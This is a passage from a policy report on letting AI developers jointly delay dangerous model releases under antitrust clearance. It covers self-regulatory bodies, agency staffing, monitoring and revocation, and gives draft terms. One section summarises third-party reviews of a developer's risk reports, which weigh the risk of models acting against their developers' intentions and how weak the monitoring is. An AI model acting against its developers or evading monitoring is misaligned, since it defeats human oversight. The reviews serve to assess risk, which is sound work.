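Congress could let the industry write rules for an agency to approve, instead of having the agency approve each agreement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes such rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA inspects them and punishes those that break the rules, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

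According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported on 17 July 2026 that the White House was considering a FINRA-style watchdog to vet the safety of AI models "with industry input". The reported plan concerns models, not agreements between developers. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) had already recommended a supervised process for writing standards, with FINRA and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, as examples. It said companies should collaborate on safety without forming anticompetitive alliances.

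Thomas gives the most detailed version and does address antitrust. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or research spending to join a single body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a biological risk test, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. The body could block the release, suspend a model that its developer released anyway, and impose fines.

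Thomas argues that such a statute would let rivals coordinate on safety without antitrust liability. Judging by how the Supreme Court has treated stock exchanges, this may depend on how closely the agency supervises them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms without giving a reason. The Court let the firms sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC could review them and did. An AI statute would be safer if it stated the immunity explicitly and limited it to rules that the agency had approved.

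The proposal also does not fully cover the 60-day agreement. In Thomas's example, a developer must hold back its own model after a bad result, but B does not have to wait when A's model fails. The body could adopt a rule requiring B to wait, and the supervising agency would then have to answer the same two questions as an agency certifying a contract.

Speed could become a problem. In finance, minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would similarly let updates to AI tests take effect immediately. If the agency had the same 60 days and the body called a stricter test level a minor update, B could wait the full 60 days before the agency had to decide whether to allow the stricter level.

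The strongest objection is that a self-regulating industry can become a cartel with official approval. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor. Thomas acknowledges the scandal and notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards. He argues that an agency could watch a dozen AI developers more closely than the SEC watches thousands of dealers, and that complying with the rules would cost little compared with the billions a frontier model already costs.

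That may be right about compliance costs, but a safety test can also exclude a rival. If A, B and C wrote a test that suited their own safeguards, D could fail it with an equally safe model. A few large companies can also coordinate more easily than thousands of small ones. The Antitrust Division would be more likely than the body's own board to notice a test that favored its authors.

### What officials have said about a waiver

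Whichever agency Congress chose, its current leaders might not want the job. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) describes Ferguson's remarks at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026 as the first public sign of how the administration viewed Amodei's request. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. He argued that the regulations would protect them from newcomers and that the exemption would make this worse. He described this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and added that the president would set AI policy.

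His argument is mainly about the combination. A certificate would address part of it if it required the developers to admit D on equal terms and came without a licensing system for new models, but the suspicion that the largest companies want to slow down while they are ahead would remain.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on the same day that the government should not give the developers "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He thought AI would be safest if its creators remained liable for what they build. A week later he repeated on CNBC that the government would not shield them from liability. He also said the developers "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

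Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations, but Bessent was answering a broader request. Even with an antitrust waiver, a hospital could still sue a developer whose model had helped somebody attack the hospital's computers. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm that AI causes. Bessent's second point is more relevant, but a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers to a competitor.

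Trump went further in a social media post that month, writing that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This is hard to reconcile with the watchdog his staff were reportedly considering in July. After *Slaughter*, he could also replace the head of any agency that certified agreements against his wishes.

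Opposition also comes from outside the administration. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington", but do not propose an agency to certify the result.

### Would binding rules make certification unnecessary?

If Congress required every frontier developer to withhold a dangerous model, A, B and C would not need an agreement, and D would have to comply too. Amodei's November outline moves in this direction, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The companies can campaign for such a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961),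 the Supreme Court held that competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for legislation, even if it would hurt their rivals.

This argument is strong, especially because certification would also need an Act of Congress. A Congress that could pass that Act could perhaps pass the other, and elected legislators would then decide who bears the burden of a delay.

But rules will leave gaps, and developers will often find them first. A law that names biological weapons would not help if developer A discovered that its model could disable power grids in a way nobody had tested for. The three developers could write an agreement about this in a few days, while an agency would need longer to write a rule. Certification would also require Congress to settle less in advance. Congress could set a general test and let the applicants propose the details, whereas a binding rule has to specify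 which models are dangerous and how long developers must wait.

The rule's effect also depends on what triggers it. If the law treated each model separately, B could keep selling a comparable model until tests of that model showed a danger. Amodei's proposed wait might not stop B either, because it applies to using a model to build its successor, not to selling it. A's result would hold back B's model only if the law required this or the developers agreed to it, and such an agreement would still need clearance.

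## What staff and expertise would the reviewing agency need?

The agency that certified safety agreements could be small. If each application took 40 weeks of specialist work, about eight specialists could review six applications a year, each within 90 days. Finishing each review in 10 working days would take about 40 specialists, most of whom would have nothing to review for most of the year. Recruiting specialists may be harder than funding their salaries, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that would apply.

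### The work in one application

For the 60-day agreement between A, B and C, the agency would have six tasks:

| Task | Who can do it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the test measures the danger | AI evaluation engineer and biosecurity scientist | The test, its full results and A's model |
| Judge whether 60 days is needed | Engineer who has built safeguards | Records of earlier repairs |
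| Look for a less restrictive alternative | Competition lawyer, with the same engineer | Draft terms and options the companies rejected |
| Define the affected markets | Economist | Prices, sales and data on customers who switched |
| Estimate the cost of delay to customers | Economist | B's sales forecasts and usage data |
| Protect secret material | Security officer and information lawyer | The whole file |

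The first task would probably take the most work. The think tank IFP points out that a model's score depends increasingly on the software around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out the model's full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it failed a question or the question was flawed. An engineer can do this work, but judging whether the answers would help somebody in a laboratory takes a biologist.

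The next two tasks overlap. If B's last three repairs took 20, 30 and 35 days, the lawyer would ask why the agreement doesn't end when B's safeguards are ready. The lawyer might also suggest that B sell its model with biology questions blocked, but would need the engineer to tell them whether users could get round the block.

To define a market, economists usually ask whether one company that controlled all the products in it could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent. If too many of B's customers would switch to older models or to D's, the market has to include those. The five-dollar loss per subscriber in the example would also need evidence, such as how many customers upgraded when B last released a model and how much more they paid. Economists at the antitrust agencies do similar work in merger cases, though usually for products already on sale.

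### What the agencies have now

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. IFP puts its budget nearer $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The figures for the other agencies are approximate, and most predate the federal staff cuts of 2025:

| Agency | Yearly budget | Staff |
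|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million to $15 million (fiscal 2026) | At most about 43 technical staff on that budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| Antitrust Division | $233 million (fiscal 2024) | Several hundred lawyers and economists |
| FTC | $426 million (fiscal 2024) | About 1,300 in late 2024, with a plan to shrink to 1,100 |
| Federal Maritime Commission | $40 million (fiscal 2024) | Somewhat over 100 |

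CAISI could employ at most 43 technical staff, and only if it spent all $15 million on them at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, including overheads. The FTC's Office of Technology, set up in 2023, started with roughly a dozen technologists, so the FTC would also have to hire or borrow people for the first task.

CAISI may get more money. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million, as FedScoop reports. IFP, which wants CAISI to grow, estimates that the center needs $26 million for a minimal version of its current duties and $84 million for all of them. Neither of IFP's estimates includes the work of certifying agreements.

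### Hiring from the companies under review

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Frontier developers can pay senior researchers several times that. CAISI can pay some scientists above the scale through special pay authorities, and IFP thinks it will have to do so for team leaders. CAISI was publicly looking for AI experts in March, according to Smith (2026).

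Turnover makes this worse at both CAISI and the Antitrust Division. CAISI lost its director in July. The Antitrust Division has more staff to draw on, but it lost two deputy heads, whom the Justice Department dismissed in July 2025, and its chief, Gail Slater, who left in February 2026.

Anyone who handles classified material about weapons needs a security clearance, which often takes six months or more. If the agency started recruiting only when the first application arrived, a 90-day deadline would pass before its new biologist could read the file. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues more generally that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, so they should start before they know which rules they want.

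Hiring engineers from the developers would also create conflicts of interest. Federal officials commit a crime if they knowingly take part in a matter that affects their own finances, so an engineer who had left A would have to sell A's shares or stay off the case. Ethics rules also normally keep new officials off matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. In most industries the agency could assign another engineer, but here three of the few leading developers would be parties to one application, and an engineer from the fourth, D, might be no more neutral.

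### How hard is the technical judgement?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and has needed much more than the published documents to do so. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal materials and written answers, and made key employees available for interviews. For a review of another report in March 2026, METR (2026) saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

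A company's own evidence can also be too weak to support a correct conclusion. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but evidence from other sources later persuaded it that Anthropic was right.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They thought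 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

More access did not resolve every question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning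 threshold by then.

An agency reviewing the 60-day agreement would need legal power to demand internal documents, question employees and test the models itself. It would also have trouble explaining its decision publicly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers catch up. B's customers might likewise see the agency's conclusion without the facts behind it. Politics could also limit what the agency publishes. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) concerned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

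Despite these reviews, someone might still be able to judge the 60-day agreement. Whether a model's answers help with one kind of weapon is a much narrower question than whether the model might ever turn against its developers, and scientists can test part of the narrower question in a laboratory.

### When experts disagree

Some of the agency's work would still depend on judgement, such as deciding which of two safety plans is more likely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced safety researchers agree on similar judgements. The researchers scored AI-written research proposals on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53 per cent before the discussion and rose to 68 per cent afterwards for judgements the researchers felt strongly about.

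The researchers agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time on the final benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals. These are the clearer cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would get about 50 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to that, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

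The study measured agreement between experts, who can agree and all be wrong, so its 23 per cent figure does not show how often an agency's experts would make mistakes. The experts in the study were also judging research that nobody had done yet, whereas officials reviewing the 60-day agreement would have test results. The study's method may be more useful to an agency than its percentages. Two reviewers who write down their views separately and then discuss them will catch simple errors, and Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose only because one researcher had misread a proposal.

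### How many people would it take?

No agency has reviewed an agreement like this one, so any staffing figure rests on guesses. Suppose the agency receives six applications a year, including requests to change the test, and that each takes 40 weeks of specialist work:

- 14 weeks for AI evaluation engineers
- 6 weeks for biosecurity scientists
- 8 weeks for competition lawyers
- 8 weeks for economists
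- 4 weeks for security and records staff.

A 90-day limit leaves about ten weeks for this work, after time for checking the file and writing the decision. A limit of 10 working days leaves two weeks at most. Suppose also that the agency must be able to handle two applications at once, and employs one support worker for every eight specialists. The costs use IFP's $350,000 per employee and its allowances for other overheads, outside contracts and computing, which add about 30 per cent:

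| | 90-day limit | 10-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists for one application | 4 | 20 |
| Specialists for two at once | 8 | 40 |
| Total with support staff | 9 | 45 |
| Yearly cost | $4.1 million | $20.4 million |

The faster system needs 36 more people and costs slightly more than the House bill would give CAISI for all its work. The amount of work is the same in both cases, so if specialists work 44 weeks a year, six applications would take up 68 per cent of the smaller group's time and 14 per cent of the larger group's. An agency could justify the larger group only if its members had other work they could drop at short notice, such as testing new models.

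The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption that each review takes 40 weeks. If the evidence is as ambiguous as what METR saw, a review could easily take 80 weeks, which would double every figure in the table. More applications would matter less under the 10-day limit, unless three arrived together. Adding staff wouldn't speed up some of the work, such as tasks that have to wait for a laboratory result.

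A cheaper option is to give only an interim answer in 10 days. If the eight specialists worked on nothing else, they could put 16 person-weeks into one application by the deadline, which is 40 per cent of the work in a full review. That might be enough to rerun A's test and read the executives' emails, but probably not to estimate what the delay costs B's customers. A second urgent application in the same fortnight would have to wait.

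### Borrowed staff, outside evaluators, fees and AI

The agency could borrow people for busy periods. IFP mentions temporary assignments from outside government and loans of staff from other agencies, but considers them stopgaps. Agencies that might lend staff are short of people too. In a GAO review described in GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, officials who buy AI for four federal agencies complained of too few data scientists and software engineers. A weapons laboratory might also recall a loaned biologist in an emergency, when the certifying agency would most need one.

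Outside evaluators already have some of the skills the agency would need. Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority of its own and too many personal ties to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. An agency could address some of these problems by hiring the evaluators itself, giving them its legal powers and checking their connections, but it would have very few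 candidates to choose from.

Fees could cover the cost, as merger filing fees already help to fund the Antitrust Division and the FTC. With six applications, the fee for each would be about $680,000 under the 90-day system and $3.4 million under the 10-day system. Either amount would be small for A, B and C, but might be significant for a start-up that wanted to join a similar agreement. Relying on fees would also give the agency an incentive to please applicants, since it could lose a sixth of its income if one group decided not to apply. Congress could weaken that incentive by charging every frontier developer a yearly fee, whether or not it applied.

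AI models could do much of the routine work, such as searching a million internal messages for discussions of launch dates or checking the code that runs a test. The TASTE results are a reason not to let the models choose between safety plans. Using them could also create a conflict of interest, since the agency might well be assessing an application from A, B and C with a model that one of those companies made.

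## How are approved agreements monitored, changed and revoked?

After approving an agreement, an authority has to check whether the companies are keeping to it and whether the facts that justified it still hold. If not, it needs a way to end the approval. Existing systems deal well with missing paperwork. The US Commerce Department, for example, has revoked export certificates because the holders did not send in an annual report. Catching companies that hide something is much harder, and ending an approval can take longer than the 60 days for which A, B and C want to hold back their models.

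### Conditions, and what a breach costs

In March 2013 the ACCC let Qantas and Emirates coordinate fares and schedules for five years. The airlines overlapped on four routes between Australia and New Zealand, where the ACCC feared that they would cut seats and raise fares. It therefore required them to offer at least as much capacity on those routes as before the alliance.

The ACCC has since relaxed the condition, as its *Application for revocation of AA1000400 and the substitution of authorisation AA1000625* (2023) explains. By 2018 Emirates had left the Auckland routes, so the ACCC dropped the minimum. It still required the airlines to report, and could order more seats between Sydney and Christchurch after a review, but it never carried out a review. Since 2023 the airlines have only had to report their seats, passengers, revenue and costs on the Christchurch route. The ACCC can use these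 figures to see whether fares are rising, but it would have to reopen the authorisation to respond.

Other conditions control how competitors talk to each other. In July 2025 the ACCC authorised the Australian Sustainable Finance Institute, whose members include banks, to design new kinds of finance with its partners until August 2030. The conditions, listed in K&L Gates' *July 2025 ESG Policy Update* (2025), require participants to follow an ACCC-approved competition protocol and to make agreements only in the institute's meetings. The institute must record who agreed to what and for how long.

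In Australia, under section 88, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)* (2010), the protection does not apply "if any of the conditions are not complied with". No official decision is needed, which makes the rule quick but harsh. The wording makes no exception for small breaches and leaves open whether one company's breach also exposes the others. If one company forgot to record a meeting as required, another might discover in court that it had lost its protection too.

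The position of American airlines is less clear. The slots that Delta and Aeromexico had to give up in 2016 included four pairs at New York's Kennedy airport, according to DLA Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture’s approval* (2026). The airlines complied. If they hadn't, they would probably have had trouble relying on their immunity, because the department can grant immunity only to the extent that airlines need it to carry out the approved transaction. But that limit doesn't end the immunity automatically, so the department might have needed a separate proceeding to end it.

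Such a proceeding can be slow. When the department later tried to end the same venture for other reasons, it took almost 20 months to get from its first proposal to a final order, which the airlines then defeated in court. Judge Branch held that the legal test for ending an approval is the same as the test for granting one, so the department may have to repeat much of its original analysis. An agency that approved a delay agreement might avoid some of that work by stating in the approval which facts would make it reconsider.

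### What shipping lines report

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements*, certain groups of ocean carriers must send the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) quarterly reports for as long as their agreement lasts, and some must also file minutes of their meetings. According to the FMC's *Agreement Monitoring*, the strictest duties apply to carriers that can agree on rates or on the supply of ships. These carriers may have to report their revenue, cargo, ship capacity and changes of service. The big alliances also warn the FMC before they cancel a sailing and tell it about delays and skipped ports. FMC staff use the figures to look for unreasonable costs or cuts in service, and read the minutes for possible violations.

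It is hard to tell whether this monitoring has caught any violations, because the account of the programme by the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) gives no example of a report or minutes revealing one. The FMC has also been dissatisfied with what carriers send. It proposed new rules in *Ocean common carriers and marine terminal operators agreements* because minutes covered substantive issues inadequately and described discussions in too little detail. According to its *May 2022 Activity Report* (2022), it began requiring the three alliances and their members to supply fuller, uniform data on prices and capacity only in the third year of the pandemic.

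The worst known gaps in monitoring concern agreements that the FMC never received. Minutes of official meetings were unlikely to mention the car carriers' secret price-fixing, or the wider agreement that MSC and ZIM allegedly withheld. Monitoring may still deter some misconduct, since carriers who know that officials read their minutes have a reason to avoid discussing forbidden subjects at meetings, although they also have a reason to leave any such discussion out of the minutes.

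An AI regulator could check some parts of the 60-day agreement more easily than others. Anyone can see whether B has released its model. But if A's head of sales told B's head of sales when A planned to launch, neither company would probably record the conversation for the regulator.

### When the facts change

An approval can become wrong without any cheating. A new model may outgrow the developers' test, for example, or D may catch up.

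The ACCC has a free procedure for small changes that do not materially alter the effect of the authorisation, and it normally takes about two months. Replacing the biological weapons test with a similar one might qualify, but extending the delay from 60 days to 90 almost certainly would not. For larger changes, the companies ask the ACCC to revoke the authorisation and substitute a new one. They have to pass the full public benefit test again, and the ACCC expects them to show what the agreement has achieved so far.

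The ACCC can also start a review itself if the companies gave it materially false or misleading information, if somebody broke a condition, or if circumstances have materially changed. The ACCC needs little analysis to conclude that circumstances have changed enough for a review. Revoking the authorisation is harder because, if anyone makes a serious objection, the ACCC must first find that the agreement no longer passes the test. The companies can then ask the Tribunal to rehear the matter.

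Interim authorisations are easier to change. In July 2024 the ACCC allowed banks and other customers of Armaguard, a cash transport company, to cooperate on short-term payments to keep the company operating. Ten weeks later the ACCC replaced this permission with one that covered more kinds of cooperation and had four conditions instead of one. It issued a third version in December and a fourth the following June. A delay agreement could need changes about as often, and a full six-month review each time would be too slow.

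### How Commerce revokes an export certificate

Commerce learns about changes mainly from the exporters. Under the U.S. Code, a certificate holder must promptly report any change relevant to the matters in its certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) also requires the holder to update its original application in an annual report, due within 45 days after the certificate's anniversary. Commerce sends a copy of the report to the Attorney General.

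If Commerce or the Attorney General has reason to believe that the exporters no longer meet the four standards, the process runs as follows:

1. Commerce asks the exporters for information. If they don't provide it, Commerce can revoke the certificate for that reason alone.
2. Commerce sends a letter setting out in detail the facts that may justify revocation.
3. The exporters have 30 days to answer, and Commerce can give them 30 more for good cause. It treats silence as an admission.
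4. If the exporters dispute important facts, officials meet them informally on request, and Commerce then proposes findings.
5. Commerce revokes the certificate or narrows it to the conduct that still complies, and gives its reasons. The decision takes effect between 30 and 90 days after Commerce notifies the exporters.
6. Anyone aggrieved can challenge the decision in court within 30 days, as with a refusal.

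The waiting time in the fifth step resembles the statute's rule that Commerce must act during a 60-day period that begins 30 days after it gives notice.

The Attorney General has more power at this stage than when Commerce issues a certificate. If the Attorney General alone determines that the exporters no longer meet the standards, Commerce must revoke or narrow the certificate. But if the exporters are the target of the investigation, the Attorney General can't send them a civil investigative demand, the Justice Department's usual way of compelling companies to produce documents before a lawsuit. The ACCC can compel anyone to produce relevant evidence when it considers revoking an authorisation, and an AI regulator would need the same power.

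The American timetable would also have to change. If Commerce sent its letter on the first day of a 60-day delay and the developers took 30 days to answer, revocation could not take effect until day 61, after B's customers had waited the full 60 days.

### The exporters who stopped writing back

Olde South Traders, which had held a certificate since 1988, failed to send the report due on 7 July 1997. According to the International Trade Administration, Commerce sent two reminders and then, in November, a formal letter by certified mail. Commerce got no answer and revoked the certificate in January 1998. The revocation took effect in February, more than seven months after the report was due. Commerce revoked Fabiano & Associates' certificate at the same time for the same reason.

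USXT lost its certificate in 2003 and C-Shore International lost its certificate in 2009, also for failing to file reports, according to International Trade Administration notices. In 2007, the International Trade Administration only modified the Refined Sugar Trading Institute's certificate, although the institute had sent an incomplete report and then ignored Commerce's letter.

None of these five cases concerned harm to competition. Commerce may have revoked other certificates on that ground, and ruling this out would require searching every notice since the programme began. Unfiled reports are also a poor guide to which exporters are abusing their certificates. A company that ignores four letters may have stopped exporting, and a group that was abusing its certificate would have good reason to file on time.

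### Are companies safe for what they did before?

Under the U.S. Code, an export certificate protects conduct that complied with its terms if the certificate "was in effect when the conduct occurred". Revoking the certificate later doesn't remove this protection, and plaintiffs can't use the revocation as evidence in an antitrust case. Customers or rivals who claim that the conduct failed to meet the four standards must sue within two years of learning of the failure and within four years of the date their claim arose.

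Australian companies also keep their protection for the period when the authorisation was in force, if they met its conditions. An American certificate obtained by fraud is void from the start, but in Australia false information is a ground for revocation, which appears to leave the earlier protection in place.

Suppose an agency revokes its approval on day 30 of the 60-day delay. By then B's subscribers have lost about $50 million, which treble damages would raise to $150 million. If revocation applied retroactively and the developers put the chance of it at 10 per cent, relying on the approval would have an expected cost of $15 million. Their lawyers might advise them not to apply, or to apply only for the common test and the auditor. Under rules like those for export certificates, the approval would still cover the first month. The developers would also get notice, reasons and a chance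 to challenge the revocation in court, none of which IEEE was entitled to when the Justice Department changed its position on patents.

But this certainty gives the developers a reason not to report changes that might end the delay. If B finishes its safeguards on day 20 and nobody tells the agency, all three developers stay protected while B's customers keep waiting. An approval should therefore require developers to report these changes promptly, and withdraw protection from any developer that conceals one.

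### Draft terms for the 60-day agreement

These terms are only an illustration of what an agency could require from A, B and C:

1. The developers tell one another only that a model has reached the dangerous level and what the danger is. They give prices, sales forecasts and launch plans to the auditor or the agency, and only if either needs them. The auditor tells each developer privately which of its own models must wait.
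2. The developers discuss a delay only in scheduled meetings with a lawyer present, and send the agency a full recording within two working days.
3. The auditor notifies the agency before a delay begins. Every week after that, it reports the latest test results and the progress of repairs on each model.
4. A developer may release its model as soon as the auditor confirms that the model is below the dangerous level, and in any case after 60 days.
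5. During a delay, each developer keeps at least as much computing capacity available for customers of its existing models as before.
6. Any other developer can join on the same terms. The auditor decides within ten working days, using published criteria, and existing members have no vote.
7. If a model from outside the agreement reaches the same level, the auditor tells the agency at once. The delay ends seven days later unless the agency finds that it still reduces the risk enough to justify the wait.
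8. The agency can suspend the agreement on two days' notice, with written reasons. The developers stay protected for what they did before, but a developer that misled the agency or shared forbidden information loses its protection for that conduct. Late paperwork has no such effect if the developer corrects it within five days.

The first term would not keep everything secret. If B had been advertising a new model and suddenly stopped, A could guess that the auditor had told B to wait. But A would not learn B's launch date, or whether B had other models nearly ready.

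The second term requires recordings because the FMC had trouble with minutes that lacked detail. A stricter version would require a government official to attend every meeting, as section 708 of the Defense Production Act does. Neither version would detect a private phone call between two chief executives.

The developers would probably argue most about the fourth term. Suppose B finishes its safeguards on day 20 and A on day 45. B could then sell its model for 25 days before A could, and A might regret having reported its failed test. But if B had to wait for A, the agreement would protect A's lead after the danger from B's model had passed. Letting B release its model on day 20 would also spare B's customers about two-thirds of their $100 million loss. The fifth term is based partly on the original Qantas condition and would stop the developers from using a delay to ration what they already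 sell.

The seventh term deals with a model like D's. B's customers would lose about $12 million during the seven days, which seems a reasonable price for checking whether D's model is as dangerous. The agency might let the delay continue if D withdrew its model after a warning. If D had published the model for anyone to download, withdrawing it would achieve little, and the agency would struggle to justify the rest of the delay.

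The auditor could test D's public models but would have no right to see its unreleased ones. It might also underestimate how dangerous a public model was if D didn't help with the testing. B would have a commercial reason to help the auditor, because evidence that D's model was equally dangerous could let B start selling its own.
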